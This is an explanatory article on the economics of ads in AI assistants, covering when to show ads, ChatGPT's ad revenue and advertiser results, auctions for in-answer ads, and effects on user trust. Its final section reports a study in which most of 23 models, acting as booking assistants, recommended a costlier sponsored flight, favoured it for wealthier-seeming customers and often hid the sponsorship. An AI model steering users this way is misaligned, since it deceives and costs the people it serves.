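Each ad-free answer she reads adds to her good experience of the assistant, which makes her more likely to come back. Once she has had enough of it, she subscribes. Each answer she reads with an ad makes her more likely to leave for good, but it also lowers the amount of good experience she needs before she subscribes. The best policy is to show an ad only when

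*p* × *R* ≥ *β* × (*W*<sub>free</sub> − *W*<sub>ad</sub>)

Here *R* is what the ad earns if she reads the answer, and *p* is the chance that she does. *W*<sub>free</sub> and *W*<sub>ad</sub> are what she is expected to bring in later if this answer has no ad or has one, respectively, and *β* is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of future money. The cost of producing the answer cancels because it is the same with or without the ad.

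Suppose a new subscriber is worth $200 to the provider in today's money, and one ad cuts the chance that a free user will subscribe by 0.05 percentage points. The ad then costs the provider 0.0005 × $200, or 10 cents, in lost subscriptions. The provider would lose money by showing an ad that earns 2 cents, but would gain 40 cents from a hotel ad that earns 50 cents. It should therefore show ads only on the few questions with high commercial intent, much as Google does with searches.

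Whether to show an ad also depends on how likely the user is to subscribe. The traveller's brother would never pay $20 a month, so the provider can't lose a subscription by showing him ads, and even the 2-cent ad is worth showing unless it makes him more likely to leave. But if the traveller is close to subscribing, the provider should withhold some ads that it would show her brother. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a user whom one more ad-free answer would turn into a subscriber, a higher subscription price strengthens the case for leaving the ad out. A higher cost of serving free users does too, because it gives the provider more reason to move that user onto a paid plan.

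Applying the rule requires the provider to measure very small effects. If 4% of free users would normally subscribe, a standard experiment would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 3.95%. OpenAI has enough users for that, but a small company would largely be guessing. Even OpenAI would see the ad revenue at once but have to wait to find out who subscribes. A company under pressure to meet a revenue target could easily give too much weight to the ad revenue.

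### What the simulations can tell us

In one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues tried their rule on 300 simulated users over 20 rounds under eight market conditions. The best policy left ads out for 64% to 93% of active free users, depending on the conditions. In all eight cases, the provider earned more by never showing ads than by always showing them.

This result supports Anthropic's policy less than it appears to, because the simulated users subscribe far more readily than real ones. Under the best policy, between 43% and 95% of them had subscribed by the end. About 4% of ChatGPT's users were paying in 2025, and OpenAI's forecast for 2026 implied at most about 10%. An ad-free answer is a good investment if half the people who read it will eventually subscribe, but a much weaker one if one in 25 will. In the simulation, subscribers also never cancel, which makes each of them worth more.

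The results also depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The best policy earned about half as much when users asked more questions that were valuable to advertisers. A provider can always decline to show ads, so better-paid ads can't by themselves make it poorer. Earnings seem to have fallen because the simulation lets a question's commercial value affect whether people read an ad-free answer. Even under the policy that never shows ads, the number of subscribers fell from 292 to 156. Zhang and colleagues did not observe this reaction in real users.

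### Why competition might mean fewer ads

An ad becomes less profitable when users can easily switch to a rival. Fewer people stay to read the answer, so the ad earns less. If 80% of users would read an answer carrying a 50-cent ad, the ad earns an average of 40 cents. If a better rival cuts that share to 60%, it earns 30 cents. The ad may also lose the provider more subscriptions, because annoyed users have a good alternative. If it lowers the chance of selling a $200 subscription by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.05, it costs the provider an average of 40 cents instead of 10. That is more than the 30 cents the ad earns, so the provider should no longer show it.

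Competition could also give the provider more reason to take ad money now. If a strong rival makes a new subscriber likely to leave soon, she might be worth $80 to the provider instead of $200. At the original 0.05 percentage points, the ad would then cost only 4 cents in lost subscriptions. Zhang and colleagues prove that stronger competition favours ad-free answers, but they assume that the long-run advantage of such answers does not shrink as rivals improve. This assumption rules out the case above, and whether it holds is a large part of what one would want to know.

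Their simulation does not support the predicted effect either. The best policy showed no ads to 84% of free users under strong competition and 86% under weak competition. This does little to refute the theory, because the gap is small and the remaining users may have differed between the two cases.

The rivals in this model also make no decisions and are only an alternative that becomes more or less attractive. Real rivals can add ads too, and an annoyed user gains little by leaving if every other free assistant has as many. Search engines competed for decades and still kept their ads. The prediction seems most plausible while at least one good free assistant has no ads, as is true of the Gemini app and Claude.

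### How ChatGPT's plans compare

OpenAI shows ads on its cheap consumer plans but not on its expensive ones, which is the general pattern in both models. The table lists the models that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

| Plan | US price per month | Ads | Default model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Go | $8 | Yes | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Plus | $20 | No | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Pro | More than Plus | No | GPT-5.6 Sol |

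The Business, Enterprise and Education plans have had no ads since OpenAI began testing them. OpenAI kept the same split between plans with and without ads when it introduced ads in 31 European countries in August, and gen-ai.news reports that Plus and Pro would also not show the picture ads OpenAI announced in October.

This pattern is weak evidence for either model, because almost any company with both ads and subscriptions would sell its more expensive plans as ad-free. The details are more informative, and some fit Ji and colleagues' model quite well. The provider in their model charges for some plans that carry a full load of ads, as OpenAI does with Go. It also uses ad revenue to improve its lowest-tier plans. In August, six months after the first ads, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a new default model for free users, a "Think" button for harder questions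 and the unlimited text chats, although cheaper computing could also explain these improvements.

The model also predicts intermediate plans with fewer ads, but OpenAI has not announced one. Someone who wants fewer ads than Go shows has to pay $12 a month more for Plus, which has no ads and a better AI model. Because Plus combines these two benefits, its sales don't measure how much people will pay just to avoid ads.

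In February, OpenAI let free users turn off ads in return for fewer messages, an option that fits the model less well. Ji and colleagues cite it as an example of a company trading ads against usage, but the provider in their model would never offer it, because that provider shows a full load of ads to everyone who values quality too little to pay for a better plan. The option makes sense if some people dislike ads but still won't pay, and the model leaves out this kind of difference between users.

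The predicted price rise for ad-free subscribers has not clearly appeared. Plus cost $20 a month before the ads arrived and still does. But the prediction compares the price with what it would have been without ads, so it would still hold if OpenAI would otherwise have cut the price. Competition may also be keeping the price down, since Claude Pro costs the same. Ji and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to see how prices change when advertisers start paying more per showing for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The price of an unchanged ad-free plan should then rise, and the price of a plan with fewer ads than the free one should fall.

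ChatGPT is harder to compare with the model of Zhang and colleagues, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it decides whether to show an ad with a particular answer. It says it matches ads to the current conversation, which fits a rule that favours questions with high commercial intent. Its ban on ads near health and politics reduces revenue on some questions for reasons outside the model. Under the model, OpenAI would also show fewer ads to people who seem likely to subscribe, but it has not said whether it does this. The "Think" button may serve a similar purpose, since it lets free users try the more careful answers that a subscription provides.

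Go doesn't fit this model, in which no subscriber sees ads. It also gives customers a second way to downgrade. A Plus subscriber who moves to Go costs OpenAI $12 a month in fees, minus whatever she brings in from ads. A free user who moves up to Go adds $8 a month in fees but no extra ad revenue if he sees as many ads as before. Leaving aside ads and the cost of serving each user, OpenAI needs three people to move up from Free for every two who move down from Plus to break even.

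The gap between Free and Go has also narrowed. When OpenAI brought Go to the United States in January, the plan offered, among other things, more messages, image creation, file uploads and memory than Free. Free users now have unlimited text chats, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Upgrades Free ChatGPT* reports that the two plans share a default model, although free users still face limits on images, file uploads and other tools. In the model of Ji and colleagues, two plans with the same quality and the same ads can't have different prices, because everyone would choose the cheaper one. Go's $8 fee therefore depends on how much people value the remaining extras. If OpenAI keeps improving Free, it will have to add something to Go, show fewer ads on it or lose more of its subscribers to Free.

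## Whether conversations contain enough moments that advertisers will pay for

A free plan with ads makes money only if free users often say things that advertisers will pay for. There are good reasons to doubt this. A chatbot that answers a question fully leaves people less reason to click than a list of search results does. In March 2025 Battelle wrote, "No one wants to click paid links inside a chat interface" (*Where’s The Business Model in Chat-Based Search?*). Many conversations also concern work, study or private matters, where it is hard to see what a shop could sell.

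### How often people ask about products

The best measurement comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), in which Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard used software to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations. Users asked about products to buy in only 2.1% of the messages, compared with about 10% for tutoring or teaching and almost 6% for health, fitness or self-care. The sample ended in June 2025, before ChatGPT had ads.

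The 2.1% leaves out conversations that could lead to a purchase but don't mention one. Seufert's family, asking how to get around Disney World without a car, would probably count as seeking information. A student practising Spanish would count as wanting a lesson, even though a company that sells lessons might pay to reach her.

Advertisers buy space in conversations that are not about shopping. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, gives that figure for Americans using ChatGPT on a desktop computer, and adds that ads were becoming more common in conversations about retail. Someone stuck on a level of a game isn't obviously about to buy anything. But the share of chats with an ad doesn't measure how much advertisers want these moments, because it would be the same whether ten companies wanted the space or one company got it cheaply.

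Conversations about work may be worth more to advertisers than sceptics expect. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* covers roughly 51,000 ad showings that the marketing agency tracked. Sellers of business software accounted for 21.7% of them, and cybersecurity and compliance firms for another 14.2%. Consumer goods and retail made up only 6.1%. Seer thinks these are the companies that always try a new channel first, so the mix will probably change. Still, a company that sells video-calling software would want to advertise to a programmer who asks, as part of his work, how to add video calls to an app.

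Seufert also expects commercial intent to emerge as a conversation goes on. According to second-hand notes on data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, posted on jc-aiwiki, 56% of ChatGPT's ads appeared after the first exchange. Whether this supports Seufert depends on how long conversations are. If the average conversation had four exchanges, three quarters of all answers would come after the first, and 56% of the ads would mean that later answers were less likely than first answers to carry an ad.

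### From $100 million to $3 billion

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), advertisers had to commit at least $200,000, paid around $60 per thousand impressions, and could not pay by results. The Keyword put the click rate in this pilot at 0.91%, about a seventh of the usual rate on Google, though it is unclear whether this was an average or one brand's result. At that rate, $60 per thousand impressions is about $6.60 a click.

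Some advertisers had trouble spending their budgets. The Keyword cites a CNBC report that one advertiser spent only 3% of its $250,000 in several weeks. Digiday's *ChatGPT ad delivery struggles are testing advertiser patience* reported that at least half of the available ad slots stayed empty even after improvements. Advertisers evidently had enough money to fill more slots in those months. OpenAI may have been cautious about showing ads, or its system may have found too few conversations that suited its few hundred advertisers. Only the second explanation would support the sceptics, and having more advertisers to choose from would partly fix that problem.

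The business then grew very fast:

| Date in 2026 | Annualized run rate | Advertisers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | More than 600 | 1 |
| August 31 | $1 billion | About 20,000 | More than 40 |
| October | – | More than 100,000 | 83 or 89 |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | – | – |
| After Cyber Monday (November 30) | $3 billion | – | – |

The March figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring ad-tech firms to make ChatGPT ads talk back* (2026), which adds that the ads had reached fewer than a fifth of eligible users. OpenAI announced the August run rate. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives advertiser counts for August and October, and a total of 83 countries. However, Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI already listed 63 countries on September 24. Another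 26 would make 89, which matches Zoltan's count.

Most of the growth came from new advertisers. In March the average advertiser was spending at a rate of up to $167,000 a year. By August the average had fallen to about $50,000, and if OpenAI still had 100,000 advertisers when the run rate reached $2 billion, it had fallen to $20,000. Small businesses joining large ones would lower the average, so the fall doesn't show that the early advertisers cut back.

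OpenAI opened its ads to small businesses by changing how it sells them. In May it introduced a self-service system, cost-per-click (CPC) bidding and tools that record what people do after a click. In July it added bidding for conversions, which are the actions an advertiser wants people to take after clicking, such as signing up or buying. The advertiser still pays by the click, but the system looks for people likely to take those actions. By the end of August most campaigns used CPC bidding or aimed for conversions. OpenAI therefore now bears more of the risk that people won't click on ads in a chat.

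Prices have fallen a long way. Direct Agents' *Inside the ChatGPT Ads Beta* reported CPMs as low as $25. Cripps reported in *What ChatGPT Ads Could Mean for Google Search Budgets* that advertisers could bid $3 to $5 a click when self-service opened. That is equivalent to a CPM of $27 to $46 if the click rate was still 0.91%. In the autumn one account was paying $1.72 a click, or a CPM of about $16 at the same click rate. Seufert had predicted in April that the CPM would fall below $60 if the number of ads on sale increased greatly. If the average CPM fell from $60 to $25 while the revenue run rate rose tenfold, OpenAI would have been showing 24 times as many ads.

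Explicit questions about products cannot account for all these ad showings. Chatterji and colleagues counted 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If 2.1% of them asked about products and each of those led to one ad at $25 per thousand showings, the ads would earn about $490 million a year. People use ChatGPT more now, but many product questions come from subscribers who see no ads, and many slots go unsold. A run rate of $2 billion a year therefore suggests that advertisers are paying to appear in a much wider range of conversations.

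### Why Cyber Monday is a poor guide to the year

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the last two run rates at an industry event in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Shoppers buy more than usual on Cyber Monday, an online sales day on the Monday after American Thanksgiving, so each click is worth more to a shop and rival shops bid up its price.

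A run rate of $2 billion means about $5.5 million a day, and $3 billion means $8.2 million. If Friar scaled up Cyber Monday alone, the extra $1 billion a year reflects a single day on which OpenAI earned $2.7 million more than normal. If she scaled up a whole week in which the other six days were normal, Cyber Monday must have brought in about $25 million, or $19 million more than usual. In either case, the shopping spike would add no more than 1% to a year's revenue at the earlier pace. Some of the increase may be lasting growth, since the business had been growing quickly all year, but January's figures will be a much better guide to how much.

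The $2 billion figure is more useful and allows a rough estimate for 2026. If the run rate climbed steadily from each reported figure to the next, ads will bring in around $800 million this year. That is about a third of the $2.5 billion OpenAI told investors to expect, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and a little over 2% of the company's projected $35 billion in revenue.

### What advertisers got for their money

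Rapid growth shows that many companies want to try ChatGPT ads, but whether they keep buying them depends on the results. In *OpenAI’s First Advertisers Can’t Prove ChatGPT Ads Work*, Perloff quotes executives at two agencies who had been unable to connect the ads to any measurable business result.

By August advertisers had better tools, but some were complaining about the results. In MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing*, Peter Jaffray of the Canadian agency Choice OMG describes spending $415 on three small campaigns in June. The ads appeared almost 9,000 times, and people clicked on them about 0.6% of the time, compared with the 2% he would expect from search ads. The 60 clicks cost about $7 each, and nobody bought anything. Nicholas Verity of Cleverly, which finds customers for other businesses, had no conversions either. OpenAI reported 57 clicks on his ads, but Google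 Analytics, which counts visits to a website, recorded fewer than 20.

The gap between clicks and visits is a serious complaint, because an advertiser who pays by the click needs to trust the count. The lack of sales is much weaker evidence. If 3% of people who click go on to buy, as Varian estimated for search ads in 2006, a campaign with 60 clicks will end without a sale about one time in six. Jaffray's campaign also ran before OpenAI introduced bidding for conversions.

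OpenAI's own examples are far more favourable. In OpenAI's *Jotform builds a new discovery and acquisition playbook*, Jotform, which makes online forms, reports that more than 10% of clicks led to a signup, at a cost about 30% lower than with paid search. It made over 100 adjustments to its campaigns to achieve this. OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline* describes a two-month test by a seller of programming tools, in which more than 70% of clicks on its ChatGPT ads became visits to its website. OpenAI also mentions an online shop whose sales over 28 days were three times its ad spending. Such a shop would still lose money if it kept 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, because it would make only 90 cents for every dollar it spent on the ads.

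OpenAI chose these customers, and the people who complain online are not a fair sample either. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) makes a broader comparison, in which a visit from a ChatGPT ad was worth 36% as much as one from a Google ad. Rijo calculates that a shop would have to pay about 26 cents a click on ChatGPT to get the same return as on Google. The one account with a known price paid $1.72, more than six times as much and almost twice the $0.89 in average sales from a visit. *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* (Southern, 2026) adds that most advertisers saw no sales from ChatGPT ad visits.

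This is the strongest evidence so far that OpenAI's prices are too high for shops. It is weaker evidence of how much a typical shop loses, because a single account may have paid an unusual price. It also applies only to companies that sell on their own websites. If a business clicks on an ad for accounting software and signs a $20,000 contract two months later, the visit itself brings in no revenue. Business software was the largest category in Seer's sample, so sales per visit may leave out much of what ChatGPT's advertisers are paying for.

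Osmundson (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*, advises advertisers to judge the ads by sales and by the number of promising customers they bring in, because cheap clicks and comparisons with Google can both mislead. At least one company that judges them this way seems fairly satisfied. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*, reports that ChatGPT ads bring in more than 1% of the finance conversions at the owner of BestMoney, a site that compares financial products. That share is small, but most companies could not buy these ads until May.

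### Sales that would have happened anyway

These figures all include anything a person does after clicking an ad, even if they would have done it anyway. Suppose 1,000 people see an ad for a tent and 20 of them buy one. If 15 out of 1,000 similar people buy the tent without seeing the ad, the ad caused only five of the 20 sales. Marketers call this difference lift. The figures overstate an ad's effect even more when an assistant shows it to people who have already decided to buy, since many of them would have found the shop by themselves.

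The usual figures can also understate how well ChatGPT ads work. A user may see the ad for the tent, carry on with the conversation and search Google for the shop the next day. If she then clicks a Google ad, Google gets the credit. This is presumably why the marketing chief of BestMoney's owner told Constantin that she looks at "lift, not last click".

INCRMNTAL sells software that estimates how many additional customer actions ads cause. Across several advertisers over 30 days, it found that each signup or app installation traced to a ChatGPT ad cost $142.68, compared with $38.76 for search ads. Yet it estimates that each additional customer action cost about 10% less on ChatGPT than on Google. Both can be true only if ChatGPT ads led to about four times as many additional actions per traced conversion as search ads did. ChatGPT users may be unusually keen, or many of them may return later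 without clicking. The result could also come from the company's statistical model, which it does not explain. The estimate covers only $1 million of spending on ChatGPT, against $27 million on Google. Social media ads cost less than half as much as either for each additional action.

An experiment would be more convincing than a model. BlueAlpha's *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue* recommends a test by region. An advertiser might take 40 similar regions, show its ads in 20 chosen at random and compare total sales, including sales in shops and sales that began with a Google search. Advertisers have run many such tests on older platforms. Haus, which sells these experiments, drew on 640 of them for *The Meta Report* (2025) and found that Meta's ads improved each brand's most important result by about 19% on average. Nobody seems to have published a randomized test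 of ChatGPT ads.

### Google's search revenue

Google has far more experience of selling ads around AI answers, and its search revenue is still growing. Mobile Dev Memo reports that it rose by 19.1% to $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and by 16.8% to $63.3 billion in the second. The number of searches reached a record in the first quarter. This suggests that AI answers haven't satisfied people so well that they stopped clicking on ads. Google's second-quarter search revenue was up $9.1 billion from a year earlier, which is 36 times what ChatGPT's ads would earn in three months at a run rate of $1 billion a year.

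Google also says that AI Overviews, which have 2.5 billion monthly users, earn money at the same rate as ordinary search. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an AI Overview appears on a results page that still has links and room for ads. A searcher who wants a hotel can skip the summary and click on a link or an ad.

Google could also earn less overall even if its revenue per search stays the same, because people may search less. Suppose someone used to make three searches before buying a laptop, and each earned Google 5 cents. If an AI Overview answers one of her questions in advance, she makes two searches and Google earns 10 cents instead of 15. Revenue could also rise, since people who like the answers may ask more questions.

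Total revenue can't show whether AI answers help or hurt Google's ad business, because many other things affect it. Suppose the number of searches rose by 15%, better ad technology raised revenue per search by 15%, and AI answers cut it by 10%. Revenue would grow by 19%, just as it would if searches rose by 10%, technology added 5% and AI answers added 3%. Google credits several parts of its business for the growth, including AI Max, a system that chooses which searches should show an advertiser's ads. It says that 500,000 advertisers use AI Max and that the system has made it possible to sell ads on billions of searches that were previously hard to sell. The figures make it hard to argue that AI answers have badly damaged Google's ad business, as many people expected, but they are consistent with either a moderate loss or a gain.

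AI Mode is a closer match for ChatGPT because it replaces the list of search results with a conversation. It has a billion monthly users, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that AI Mode and AI Overviews let it show ads on longer, more complex searches. But Alphabet reports all search revenue as one figure, which doesn't show how much AI Mode earns. According to the notes on Similarweb's data, 98.5% of AI Mode's ads appear on the first answer, where it most resembles ordinary search. Google started adding ads to follow-up questions in the United States in October, so its results over the next year should make it clearer whether the later parts of a conversation are worth much to advertisers.

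### Selling a place inside the answer

OpenAI auctions an ad slot below the answer, much as Google auctions a place in a list. The slot has a known size, and the answer above it stays the same.

An assistant could instead mention the advertiser in the answer, where users are less likely to overlook it. Such a mention is harder to auction than a place in a list of search results, where the slots exist before anyone bids and putting one hotel's ad at the top doesn't change what the other results say. An answer has no slot until the model writes a sentence, and the winner of the auction changes what the model writes.

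*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), by MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi, Sébastien Lahaie, Keivan Rezaei and Suho Shin, proposes dividing an answer into segments, such as sentences or paragraphs, and holding an ad auction for each. The system scores every ad by multiplying its bid by its relevance, which represents how likely the user is to click. It then picks an ad at random, with better odds for higher scores, and the model includes that ad when it writes the segment.

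In the invented search auction with one slot, advertisers A, B and C had scores of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.10, and B won every time. If the winner is instead chosen at random in proportion to score, B would win 44% of the time (0.24 out of a total of 0.54), A 37% and C 19%. The random choice gives up some value to share the space more fairly. Fair sharing matters more when one answer contains several segments, because the same company could otherwise win them all.

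The system chooses by multiplying each score by a random number. If A's number is 1.5, B's is 1 and C's is 0.8, the scores become 0.30, 0.24 and 0.08, so A wins. A pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random numbers. Its click rate was 5%, so this is 0.24 ÷ (0.05 × 1.5), or $3.20 a click, compared with its bid of $4. With this rule, advertisers do best to bid what a click is worth to them, as in an ordinary auction for a single slot.

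Selling mentions inside an answer raises some problems that selling places in a list of ads does not. The system has to estimate how many people will click on a mention before the model has written it. Separate auctions within one answer might also lead the model to recommend one hotel in the second paragraph and its rival in the third, which would make the answer odd and each mention less valuable. OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, so it couldn't use this kind of auction, or earn any extra money from it, without breaking that promise.

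### Growth compared with early Google and Facebook

OpenAI's ad business has started faster than Google's or Facebook's did. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, estimated in September that OpenAI's would take in $500 million in its first full year. Adjusting for inflation, he puts Google's revenue at $169 million in the first year after it launched AdWords and Facebook's at $80 million in the first year after it launched ads in its News Feed. His estimate for OpenAI now looks too low. His figure for Google seems to include licensing revenue, and advertising alone would be closer to $130 million.

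But OpenAI started with a much larger audience. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so $800 million in 2026 would be less than 80 cents per user. Facebook would have needed 100 million users to earn that little per user from $80 million, but it had opened to the general public only in 2006 and had a small fraction of that number. Google would have needed more than 160 million users to earn that little from $130 million of ads, at a time when only around half a billion people were online and several search engines were competing for them. Relative to audience size, OpenAI's start was clearly slower than Facebook's and may have been slower than Google's.

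This comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, since many of its users could not have seen an ad for most of the year. A fairer one would count only users in countries and on plans with ads, for the months the ads ran, but OpenAI hasn't published that number. The early growth of Google and Facebook also owed a lot to companies moving their budgets online. Battelle notes that less than 5% of marketing budgets went to digital advertising in 2001, compared with more than 70% now, so OpenAI has to take more of its ad revenue from other digital platforms.

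OpenAI's plans assume that its ad revenue will grow much faster than Google's did. Google's ad revenue, before payments to partner sites, rose about sixfold between 2001 and 2002. If OpenAI's rose sixfold from $800 million in 2026, it would reach $4.8 billion in 2027, less than half of the $11 billion that Axios says OpenAI has forecast.

### Data that would settle the dispute

OpenAI could answer much of the question by publishing what it earns per thousand answers to free users, by topic and country, for an ordinary month such as February. If travel, shopping and software brought in nearly all the money, ads would depend on a small part of ChatGPT's uses, as the sceptics say. If conversations about study, games and hobbies also brought in a worthwhile amount, Seufert would be right that an assistant can sell ads in almost any conversation. It would also help to know how many advertisers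 compete for each slot, because a price set with only one bidder is weak evidence of what the moment is worth.

Outsiders could learn a lot from which advertisers stay. A company may spend $5,000 on a new channel out of curiosity, but it will rarely spend it again the next year without results. If the businesses that joined in May are spending more by May 2027, they have probably found the ads profitable. If OpenAI's ad revenue grows only because new companies replace those that leave, growth will slow when few companies are left to try the ads.

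The remaining uncertainty is about cause and effect, and only experiments can resolve it. A few dozen advertisers in different industries could run regional tests of ChatGPT and Google ads at the same time and publish the results, whatever they were. Google could withhold AI answers from some randomly chosen users for several months and compare its revenue per user in that group with its revenue per user from everyone else. It has the users and tools to run this test, and may well have done so already.

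## Whether advertising makes answers less useful or less trusted

Ads could make an assistant worse even if they earn its provider a lot of money. Critics worry about four separate harms, each of which needs its own evidence. The table shows how each could affect the traveller who asks a free chatbot about hotels in Vienna.

| Possible harm | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer favours a sponsor | The assistant recommends a hotel because the hotel pays | Many answers to the same question, some written with a sponsor and some without |
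| Users doubt a sound answer | She ignores good advice because there is a hotel ad below it | A random half of users see an ad with the same answer, and researchers record who follows the advice |
| Users hold back information | She doesn't mention her bad knee, and the hotel turns out to have no lift | What people type and which settings they choose, with and without ads |
| The provider designs for time spent | The assistant spreads its advice over five replies to make room for more ads | How long and how useful conversations are, for users of the same model with and without ads |

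If OpenAI keeps its promise to separate ads from answers, hotels cannot buy recommendations from ChatGPT. But an ad below an answer could still make a traveller doubt the advice or share less about herself, and it gives OpenAI a reason to prolong the conversation.

### Trust in labelled and hidden ads

In an experiment by Haofei Qin, Mingfeng Lin and Han Zhang (2026), people trusted an AI less when a product they had asked for carried an advertising label, because the AI seemed less neutral. Ji and colleagues, who summarize the experiment, give the direction of this effect but not its size. Someone who rates an assistant a little lower may still follow its advice just as often.

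Lower trust is a harm only if the advice was sound. A traveller should be suspicious of a recommendation that the hotel paid for, and a label that makes her suspicious is useful. But if the assistant chose the hotel on its merits and the provider sold only the ad below the answer, she may reject good advice for no reason.

People react differently to ads they don't notice. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalized ads into its answers, and tested it on 179 people. Participants tended to trust some versions with ads more than a version without them. Most began to dislike the ads only when the questionnaire asked about products and advertising. Fifty-three participants mentioned worse answers as a drawback of ads in chatbots and 39 mentioned bias, but only 22 said the ads had lowered their own trust.

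Users may therefore trust a provider somewhat less when it labels its ads honestly, while hidden ads do little damage to trust until someone exposes them. A company that tracked only its trust ratings would have an incentive to hide its ads.

### What people say they will do

In May 2026, three months after ads arrived in ChatGPT, the market research company Zappi surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI assistants. According to its *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalization at all, and another 25% said they would keep memory features on but opt out of ad targeting. Among users of free plans, 60% said they would stay if the plan had ads, 17% would pay for a version without ads and 17% would switch to another assistant.

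The 27% is the main evidence that users might hold back information, but it only measures stated intent to change a setting. Changing the setting might not help. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described ChatGPT in August as picking ads from the current conversation and not from past chats or memories. Where this is the case, turning off memory doesn't affect the ads. A user who doesn't want ads based on her bad knee has to leave it out of her question, and then she gets a worse answer.

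Respondents in other surveys seem more hostile to AI ads. Fortune (2026) reported that 41% of American adults call them intrusive, while 33% say it depends on how personalized the targeting is. EMARKETER's *Most genAI users reject AI ads and shopping agents alike* reports that 46% of AI assistant users in a January survey resisted both ads and shopping agents. These results are compatible with Zappi's 60%, because people can find ads intrusive and keep using the product, as most television viewers have done.

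These answers are not reliable forecasts, partly because people can say they would pay without having to do so. If 17% of a billion free users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $41 billion a year, more than the $35 billion OpenAI projects from all its products in 2026. Zappi's respondents were also unusual, since 31% had access to a premium plan. Asking people about ads can also create the worry the question is meant to measure, as Tang's participants showed. Zappi says its survey captures the direction of opinion and does not forecast precise behaviour.

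Some survey answers about ads are more consistent with people's behavior than they first appear. In the same survey, 43% said they would probably click through to an advertiser's website after seeing a relevant ad, yet people clicked on only 0.91% of ads in ChatGPT's pilot. Both figures could be right, because at that rate someone who sees 60 ads has about a 42% chance of clicking at least once.

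In experiments with an imagined version of ChatGPT, *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that free users preferred a service with ads and paying users preferred a subscription. The two groups may have different tastes, or people may just prefer the plan they already have. Telling these explanations apart requires observing what people choose when the ads are real.

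### What people have done since the ads began

ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by about half between October 2025 and autumn 2026, so ads evidently did not drive away enough free users to stop its growth. But many free users live in countries where ChatGPT has no ads, and its audience might have grown faster without ads anywhere. OpenAI also improved the free plan in August, the same month it brought ads to much of Europe, so a before-and-after comparison there would mix the two effects.

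Cancellations of ChatGPT Plus are no better as a measure, because Plus subscribers don't see the ads. Paying users did react in December 2025, when some of them saw app suggestions that looked like ads. Ji and colleagues cite a TechCrunch report that OpenAI turned the suggestions off after a controversy. OpenAI had an obvious reason to listen to people paying $20 a month. Free users who complain have less bargaining power, although they can leave more easily.

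Since February, OpenAI has let free users turn off ads in return for fewer messages. Their choices are a better measure than surveys of how much ads bother them. If many people accept a much lower limit, ads bother them a good deal. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the share of users who turn ads off.

OpenAI could show no ads to a random group of free users for a year, then compare them with users who do see ads on how often they return, how much they reveal about themselves and how many subscribe. A shorter test might miss a slow loss of trust. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this experiment, and the company has little reason to publish a bad result.

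### Whether ads make conversations longer

OpenAI has pledged not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported in October that it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. A longer wait gives the user more time to look at the ad. This gives OpenAI a reason to care less about speed, though it doesn't show that OpenAI has slowed anything down.

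There is no good public evidence yet that ads have lengthened conversations in any assistant. One possible measure is how many questions an assistant asks, since each one prompts another reply. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) counted these questions as part of an audit of shopping advice. When ChatGPT named a product, it also asked a clarifying question 82% of the time. Gemini, which has no ads, did so 94% of the time. A high count may therefore reflect efforts to clarify what the user wants, and a useful test would have to measure whether users got what they needed in fewer steps.

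### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

There is much better evidence on whether a model will favour a sponsor if its operator wants it to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not order them to. Each model chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer.

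Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. An assistant that can guess a customer's income can therefore favour the sponsor when the customer is least likely to object.

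In another test, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor, but most models brought up a sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. However, when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

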